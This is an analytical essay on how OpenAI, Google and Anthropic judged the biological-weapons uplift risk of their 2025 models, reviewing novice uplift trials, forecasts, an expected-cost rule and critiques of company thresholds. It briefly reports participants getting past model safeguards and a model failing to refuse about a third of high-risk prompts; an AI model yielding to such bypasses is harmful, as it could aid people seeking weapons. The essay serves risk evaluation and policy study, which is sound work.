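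A joint reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, points to a different obstacle. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks for the cloning task. Part of that task is done entirely on a computer, where participants choose the right materials and a suitable method before starting any lab work. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the group with models as getting the materials right. Only 12 of them (21 per cent) then succeeded, which made hands-on skill look like the main difficulty.

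But many of the 56 had ordered several materials, only some of them correct. The notebooks showed that just 29 people used a workable combination of materials and method in their last attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41 per cent. The people who chose correctly may have been more able, so the others might not have done as well with better advice. Still, much of the failure happened at a step where a model could in principle have done all the work, and the models often gave wrong advice.

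### Why novices did much better on a computer

A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a far larger effect. The study, a project of SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Ten people with no scientific background answered six sets of questions over two months, alternating between having models and having only the internet. Another 47 people, with technical training and some programming experience, typically did one longer task each, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

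The headline result, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, roughly three and a half times as high.

| Test | Internet only | Internet and models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
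| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | not given here | 25.3% | 32.5% |
| Long-form virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | not given here |

Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may favor the novices.

The difference in tasks probably explains most of the gap between the two studies. A novice answering questions can submit a model's correct answer, but a novice in a laboratory still has to carry out the work, notice when it goes wrong and find out why. The models also scored high on these question sets without human involvement, so much of what Zhang and colleagues measured was whether people passed on the models' correct answers.

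Novices who had models often did worse than the models working alone. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2 per cent, almost twice as much as novices with models. Some of those participants had experience evaluating models, so novices in the laboratory trial, who received four hours of general instruction, may have been further behind. However, people in that trial who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and 40 per cent of the group never uploaded a picture to a model. Those who used the models more may not have used them more skilfully, but there is no evidence in the data that practice alone would have closed the gap.

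Novices did better in the computer study than in the laboratory trial, but safeguards can't explain the difference, because the models' safeguards were on in the computer study and the classifiers were off in the laboratory trial. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6 per cent of participants with models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past safeguards. That figure is worrying, although some of those participants may never have triggered a refusal. Time doesn't explain the difference either, since the laboratory participants had up to 156 hours.

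The long-form virology task was the only test in the computer study on which models did not help. The researchers gave participants the key scientific paper, and the two groups scored about the same. They suspect that providing the paper turned a literature search into a reading exercise. If so, much of the help models gave novices was in finding the right source, the ability that had most impressed the experts who tried ChatGPT agent. The result is shaky, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

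### Which of the tested models carried a label

Neither study names ChatGPT agent or Deep Think among its models. The classifications below are the companies' own, date from summer 2025, and cover only biological or CBRN risk.

| Model | Laboratory trial | Computer study | Company's classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini | yes | yes | below High |
| GPT-5 | from 7 August | not named | treated as High |
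| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | yes | no CBRN alert |
| Claude Opus 4 | yes | from about halfway | stronger protections, as a precaution |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | yes | not named for novices | no stronger protections |
| ChatGPT agent | not named | not named | treated as High |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | not named | not named | CBRN alert threshold reached |

GPT-5 was therefore the only model in either study with a High label, and participants in the laboratory trial could use it for at most about the last 12 of their 39 sessions. The results provide very little evidence about GPT-5. They are mainly evidence about o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, though only 11 per cent of participants in the computer study used Opus 4.

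### What the results imply for the two decisions

The laboratory trial supports OpenAI's judgment that o3 was below High. Few novices completed the core tasks with models, and about as many did so without them. The novices without models had internet access with AI blocked, which is close to the threshold's 2021 baseline. ChatGPT agent resembled o3 on most tests, so the trial also makes it less likely that the agent had High capability. However, the trial provides no direct evidence about the agent's improved searching, and the doubling it could not rule out might well count as "meaningful" assistance.

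The trial is harder to compare with Google's threshold. Its control group matched Google's baseline exactly, but the definition in force in August 2025 required both significant help with protocols and a substantial result from that help. Participants with models got further through most protocols than the control group but did not finish more often, which looks like some assistance with little result. This fits Google's later finding that Deep Think had not reached the CCL, but the trial tested a weaker, related model, and Google did not say whether it had used the trial to reach that finding.

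Both companies had relied heavily on specialists' impressions, and the trial gives some reason to discount these. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a post by Parry, Williams and colleagues for the Forecasting Research Institute, reports predictions of the trial's outcome from 77 people: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of the trial's participants would finish the core tasks without models and 27 per cent with them.

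The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30 and 40 per cent. They mainly overestimated what novices can do unaided, an easy mistake for people who have done the work for years. The groups were small, so their ranking is uncertain. The experts OpenAI and Google consulted had used the models, which these forecasters may not have done, but they too had to imagine how a beginner would perform.

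None of this makes the precautions a mistake, because no company could fit a trial like this between finishing a model and releasing it. The trial ended five weeks after OpenAI's decision and three weeks after Google's, and the full results did not come until February 2026. In a post for METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, Righetti wrote that the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and that four new frontier models came out while it ran.

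Righetti proposes running trials about every six months and using cheaper tests in between. He also argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good ones take months to develop and improve with use. OpenAI and Google did something close to this. The approach depends on being able to tighten a model's safeguards after release, so it would not work for models with published weights, such as gpt-oss.

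A weak result could also be a reason to relax safeguards, but few of the forecasters changed their estimates much in response. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the outcome, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

### Models released since

All of these results describe models that their makers have since replaced. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in the cloning task, and that they handle badly written questions much better than the older models did. Both changes should help beginners in particular. In the RAND study *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that recent gains on biology tests are concentrated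 in the difficult tasks that researchers think matter most for real-world risk.

These findings are still about models, not people using them. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described larger uplift from newer models as something future trials could find. Active Site has committed to repeating its trial. After seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters expected only 7 per cent of novices with models to complete the core tasks in a repeat with 2026 models, rising to 11 per cent by 2030. If instead 25 per cent of novices with models and 5 per cent of those without completed the tasks, the forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7 per cent.

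## The two companies' standards of evidence compared

OpenAI and Google released their models while the laboratory trial was still running, so each had to decide how much doubt justified precautions. They took similar ones but gave different reasons.

| Point of comparison | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Google, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| What it said it knew | "do not have definitive evidence" of High capability | "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the CCL |
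| Formal status | treated as High | alert threshold reached, CCL undecided |
| Evidence it gave most weight | a small gain over models already "on the cusp" | expert red-teaming and the model's general capabilities |
| Baseline in its rule | tools available in 2021 | no generative AI |
| Baseline in its main evidence | earlier models | web search, in the experts' judgement |
| Who decided | leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | the Responsibility and Safety Council |
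| What followed | the full High safeguards, on a release to paying subscribers | extra safeguards and a safety case, on a more limited release |
| What it disclosed | most test results and some measurements of the safeguards | question-set scores, but no expert estimates or safeguard results |
| What would end the precaution | not stated; it later mentioned wet-laboratory studies | not stated beyond "further study" |
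| Later finding on this model | none published | CCL not reached (November 2025) |

### What each company claimed to know

A company can truthfully say both that it has no definitive evidence that a model has a capability and that it cannot rule the capability out. If "definitive" means at least 95 per cent sure and "ruled out" means less than 1 per cent likely, both statements are true whenever the company's estimate falls between those figures, which covers nearly every case that people would argue about.

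OpenAI's lack of definitive evidence of High capability could not be a reason to add safeguards, because it had no such evidence for its earlier models either. It also had to argue that small gains add up. Google needed no further argument, because its reason for acting was that it could not rule out the capability.

The clearest terms for this comparison come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. Rule-out tests can show that a model is below a threshold, and rule-in tests can show that it has crossed one. Rule-in tests are much more difficult to run because they require consistent success on harder tasks and usually involve trials with people.

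Most of Anthropic's tests, and in effect nearly all of OpenAI's and Google's, could rule out a dangerous capability but not confirm one. Once models did well on them, about the strongest conclusion the companies could draw was "cannot rule out."

The status each company chose also affected what it published later. Because Google had left the CCL undecided, readers knew that an answer was outstanding, and Google gave one in November. OpenAI applied the High safeguards without promising to settle whether ChatGPT agent needed them, and has not published a finding either way. A year later, OpenAI was still "treating" its GPT-5.6 models as High in biology. The cautious wording seems deliberate, since OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states outright that the model "meets our Critical threshold" in cybersecurity.

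Google's negative finding doesn't show that its standard was the better guide, because the models were different and outsiders cannot check Google's reasoning. OpenAI's record leaves open whether ChatGPT agent reached the High threshold, although the laboratory trial makes it somewhat more likely that it did not. Google's approach was better in one respect, since it committed the company to finding out whether its model had the capability.

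### Evidence, baselines and decision-makers

Google said which evidence counted most but did not publish the figures, while OpenAI published many figures without saying which had counted. Outsiders therefore lack the information to repeat either company's judgement.

Google also wrote that its "evolving evaluations process" had made it better at identifying areas of significant uplift, which suggests that it tested Deep Think more thoroughly than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

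According to Google, its outside testers had regularly found that earlier Gemini models could not turn knowledge into complete, error-free protocols that someone could act on. Google treated that kind of consistent, verified detail as what a model would have to give a low-resourced attacker to reach the CCL. This helps explain how a model could worry experts and trigger an alert by giving substantial help at a few stages, yet still fall short of the CCL.

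In its main evidence, Google came closer than OpenAI to using the baseline set by its own rule. Google's experts compared the model with web search, a reasonable stand-in for having no generative AI, though they gave opinions rather than measurements. OpenAI's main argument compared the agent with earlier models, not with the tools of 2021 that its rule names.

Outside experts supplied evidence to both companies, though neither company gave an outsider a vote. This is normal for the industry, but it means the people weighing public harm worked for the company that a delay would hurt.

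### When a low probability is enough

A simple expected-cost rule explains why a company might act before it has confirmed a danger. Let *p* be the probability that a model has reached the threshold, *H* the harm that safeguards would avert if it has, and *C* the cost of the safeguards, including the lost value to honest users whom they obstruct. The company should act when

*p* × *H* > *C*

or, put another way, when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ *H*.

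The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model that has reached the threshold would, without safeguards, have a 1 in 500 chance of enabling an attack that kills 50,000 people. That is 100 expected deaths. At $10 million per life, the expected harm is $1 billion, and safeguards that prevent 80 per cent of it avert $800 million. If the safeguards cost $40 million, the company should apply them whenever it thinks the chance that the model has reached the threshold is above 5 per cent (40 ÷ 800). At 10 per cent, they avert an expected $80 million, twice their cost, even though the model probably hasn't reached the threshold.

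The conclusion depends heavily on *H*. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 500, *H* falls to $80 million and the company should act only if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 50 per cent. Two people who agree that this chance is 10 per cent can therefore disagree about whether to restrict the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a wide-ranging review of research on AI risks, the main evidence gaps lie in turning demonstrated capabilities into estimates of risk. More question sets would do little to close these gaps.

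Someone could use a rule like this to justify any precaution by imagining a harm large enough to outweigh its cost. The estimate of *H* therefore needs to be defensible, and trials with real beginners help to supply the evidence for it. The cost side can also include lives, since safeguards that obstruct vaccine researchers may delay treatments. With some plausible numbers, doing nothing is the better choice under the rule.

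Safeguards can also cost less once a company has built them. Suppose $30 million of the $40 million in the example pays for building the safeguards and $10 million for running them on each new model. The probability that justifies using them on the next model then falls from 5 per cent to 1.25 per cent. This would explain why OpenAI kept the High label on GPT-5 when its test results had hardly changed, and why Google kept its safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro after finding the model below the alert threshold. Either company could have made its choice without believing its model was dangerous.

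The rule sets a different threshold for society than for a company thinking only of itself, because the company pays most of the cost while the public suffers most of the harm. If the company in the example expected to bear only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and damage to its reputation, it would wait until the probability reached 50 per cent. OpenAI and Google may well have considered the harm to the public too, but nothing they published shows what threshold either used.

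Neither company published a probability that its model had reached the threshold, or a figure for the drawbacks of its safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards would sometimes block safe uses but did not quantify this, and thought they were more likely to refuse too much than too little. Google reported that Deep Think did 9.9 per cent worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro on a test of following instructions safely, but it did not say how much of the drop came from the new safeguards. The experts' unpublished estimates of an attacker's chances would have been useful for calculating *H*.

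A company that releases a model has already made a judgement about the risk. Publishing such numbers as a wide range, with the reasons for it, would let others see how cautious that judgement was, although the numbers would be rough and journalists might report a 10 per cent estimate as a measurement.

### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had faced a similar choice in May 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy assigns each model an AI Safety Level (ASL) with its own protections, and all its models until then had been at ASL-2. The policy requires ASL-3 for a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

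Anthropic's written rule put the burden of proof on showing that a model was safe. The company explained that the higher standard applies if a model reaches the threshold, or if the company has "not yet determined" that the model is sufficiently far below it, so doubt alone creates the obligation. Yet in the same announcement Anthropic described its decision as one the policy "allows", because it may apply a higher standard than it is sure it needs. If Anthropic could not show that Opus 4 was well below the threshold, the higher standard would have been mandatory under the first description.

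Unlike the other two companies, Anthropic also had a trial comparing people with and without access to an unprotected version of its model. In July, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one such trial for Anthropic and none for the six other developers it covered, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's quiz study, published that month, tested the agent with its safeguards on, so it could not provide the same evidence.

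In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group had only basic internet resources. Anthropic judged that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that five times or more would add significant risk.

| Group | Average score | Uplift over the control group |
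|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 times |

Opus 4's result was below 2.8, so on a strict reading Anthropic could have cleared the model. The company decided that the result was "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. That was sensible with groups this small, because at the extremes of the margins the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.3 (50 ÷ 38) to 6.3 (76 ÷ 12), a range that contains both of Anthropic's cut-offs. The trial also measured written plans, which are a weak proxy for doing the work, and every participant made critical mistakes.

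Anthropic set two cut-off scores for another test, which consisted of two long virology tasks. A score below 50 per cent meant it could rule out ASL-3 capability, a score above 80 per cent counted as ruling it in, and scores in between called for more evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83 per cent on one task and 72 per cent on the other, but Anthropic still did not conclude that it had crossed the threshold. Sonnet 4 scored 55 and 63.5 per cent, both in the middle range, and Anthropic cleared it.

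Anthropic could defend both decisions. Opus 4 answered only 17 of 33 questions on biological weapons better than experts did, far below the 27 that would have raised concern. Deloitte's red-teamers found that both models still made errors that would have stopped many attackers, and they considered Sonnet 4 clearly weaker than Opus 4. But the published cut-offs did not decide the outcome, and Anthropic relied on judgement much as OpenAI and Google did. The cut-offs were still useful because outsiders can see where Anthropic's judgement departed from them.

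Anthropic's decision involved more people and groups than the other companies described for theirs. One team tested the models and wrote a report, a second team criticised it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then chose the safety level. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust also received the full results. All of these are part of Anthropic's own governance, although the company also consulted outside experts.

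Anthropic and OpenAI both worried that gradual changes could hide the crossing of a threshold, which Anthropic called a "frog-boiling effect". OpenAI took this as a reason to treat ChatGPT agent as High. One of Anthropic's tests for its next level, ASL-4, had no clear pass mark, so Anthropic compared its new models with the previous one. Because of the frog-boiling effect, it refused to count a similar score as strong evidence of safety. The two uses are consistent, and Anthropic's reasoning would also have been a reason to doubt OpenAI's clearance of o3.

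Readiness was also a factor. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it began preparing the protections for models it expected soon, although its latest model at the time did not need them. It added that it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. Neither OpenAI nor Google included such a condition when it released its model.

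The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups all three releases as cases in which developers added safeguards after "being unable to exclude the possibility" that their models could help novices. That is close to what Google and Anthropic wrote, but it fits OpenAI less well, since OpenAI did not give its reason in those terms in July 2025 and only later described its practice that way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes Deep Think's alert without mentioning Google's November finding that the model was below the CCL, so a reader might think the question was still open.

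The same report rates the evidence on real-world uplift as mixed, and the one positive study it describes is Anthropic's. It also mentions a larger trial, coordinated by the Frontier Model Forum, that had not yet published results. Those results came out the same month and showed no large effect on the complete laboratory sequence, which makes the evidence for uplift look weaker than the report suggested.

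### Objections to acting on unconfirmed capability

Critics can fairly complain that outsiders cannot check a standard that leaves so much to judgement. In the three decisions above, the companies used their discretion to add protection. But OpenAI also used its discretion to clear o3, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic with Sonnet 4, and all three models had done well on some of the tests. Those decisions need the closest scrutiny, because wrongly clearing a dangerous model leaves it with weaker safeguards.

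Companies can answer that secrecy is sometimes necessary and that the law limits what they can test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that researchers could break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons by studying how AI helps with weapons development or by publishing their results. Much of the relevant data is also classified. These are serious obstacles to rule-in tests and one reason confirmation is so hard. But they don't justify a company withholding its estimated probability, or the probability at which it would act, since neither would help an attacker.

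Independent testers provide part of the missing check. SecureBio publishes its own reports on OpenAI's models, including unfavorable results such as GPT-5.6 Sol's failure to refuse about a third of high-risk prompts. But such testing depends on the developer granting access, and SecureBio thanked OpenAI for the opportunity. Its report also covers only what the model did, not how OpenAI weighed the results. A stronger arrangement would give an outside body the full evidence and let it publish whether it agrees with the classification.

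Precaution will produce false alarms, which is another complaint about it, but the expected-cost rule shows why they are not necessarily a fault. A company that acts on a 10 per cent probability should expect nine out of ten such precautions to prove unnecessary, as Google's did with Deep Think. If a company took many precautions and all of them proved unnecessary, that would be worrying, because it would suggest that the company's probabilities were too high.

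False alarms mostly harm people who did not choose the precautions, such as biologists who get vaguer answers. Trusted access programmes reduce this harm but favour researchers at established institutions, who can pass the vetting more easily. If a company never looks for evidence that its precaution is unnecessary, the harm can continue indefinitely.

False alarms might also lead people to take later warnings less seriously. There is some sign of this at OpenAI, where every flagship model since ChatGPT agent has carried the High label. OpenAI applied the label to GPT-5 and kept it as virology scores rose considerably, so nobody could learn of the rise from the label. One remedy would be to separate the protections a model has from the company's estimate of how likely the model is to need them, which the label now combines. Google's separate alert threshold comes closer to this.

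Wrongly judging a model safe could be worse than wrongly judging it dangerous. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that flawed safety assessments may create a false sense of security and so make an attack more likely. They especially criticize assessments that count on beginners failing for lack of tacit knowledge, and cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. One person's success is weak evidence of how often others would succeed. The laboratory trial partly supports both sides, since many novices learned cell culture without a teacher but very few completed all the core tasks. Brent and McKelvey's warning still matters for a company that might remove its safeguards after one reassuring result.

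A less obvious risk is that companies will take precautions instead of measuring the capability, since a company with full safeguards in place has little reason to find out whether its model has it. A company can avoid this by committing in advance to a study and a date, as Google partly did when it promised further work on Deep Think.

The hardest objection to answer is that a company can change its own threshold. Google rewrote its CBRN level after the Deep Think alert but before finding that the model was below that level. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* made a related complaint, reporting that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time a model reached ASL-3. The company's May 2025 policy did not define ASL-4, even though the company was treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was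 outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels work.

The reply is partly fair. Anthropic did describe its ASL-4 concerns in its system card, as substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes, and called that work preliminary. Companies wrote these policies with little experience, and it would be odd if they never improved them. But Anthropic announced that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 while its policy did not define that level, so readers had to look elsewhere to learn what it had ruled out.

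If a company raises its threshold, fewer models will reach it, but those that do will be more dangerous. A model just below the new threshold is as dangerous as it was before the change. A company that weighed expected harm against the burden of safeguards would have no reason to drop them for that model, but one that considered only whether the model reached the threshold could drop them.
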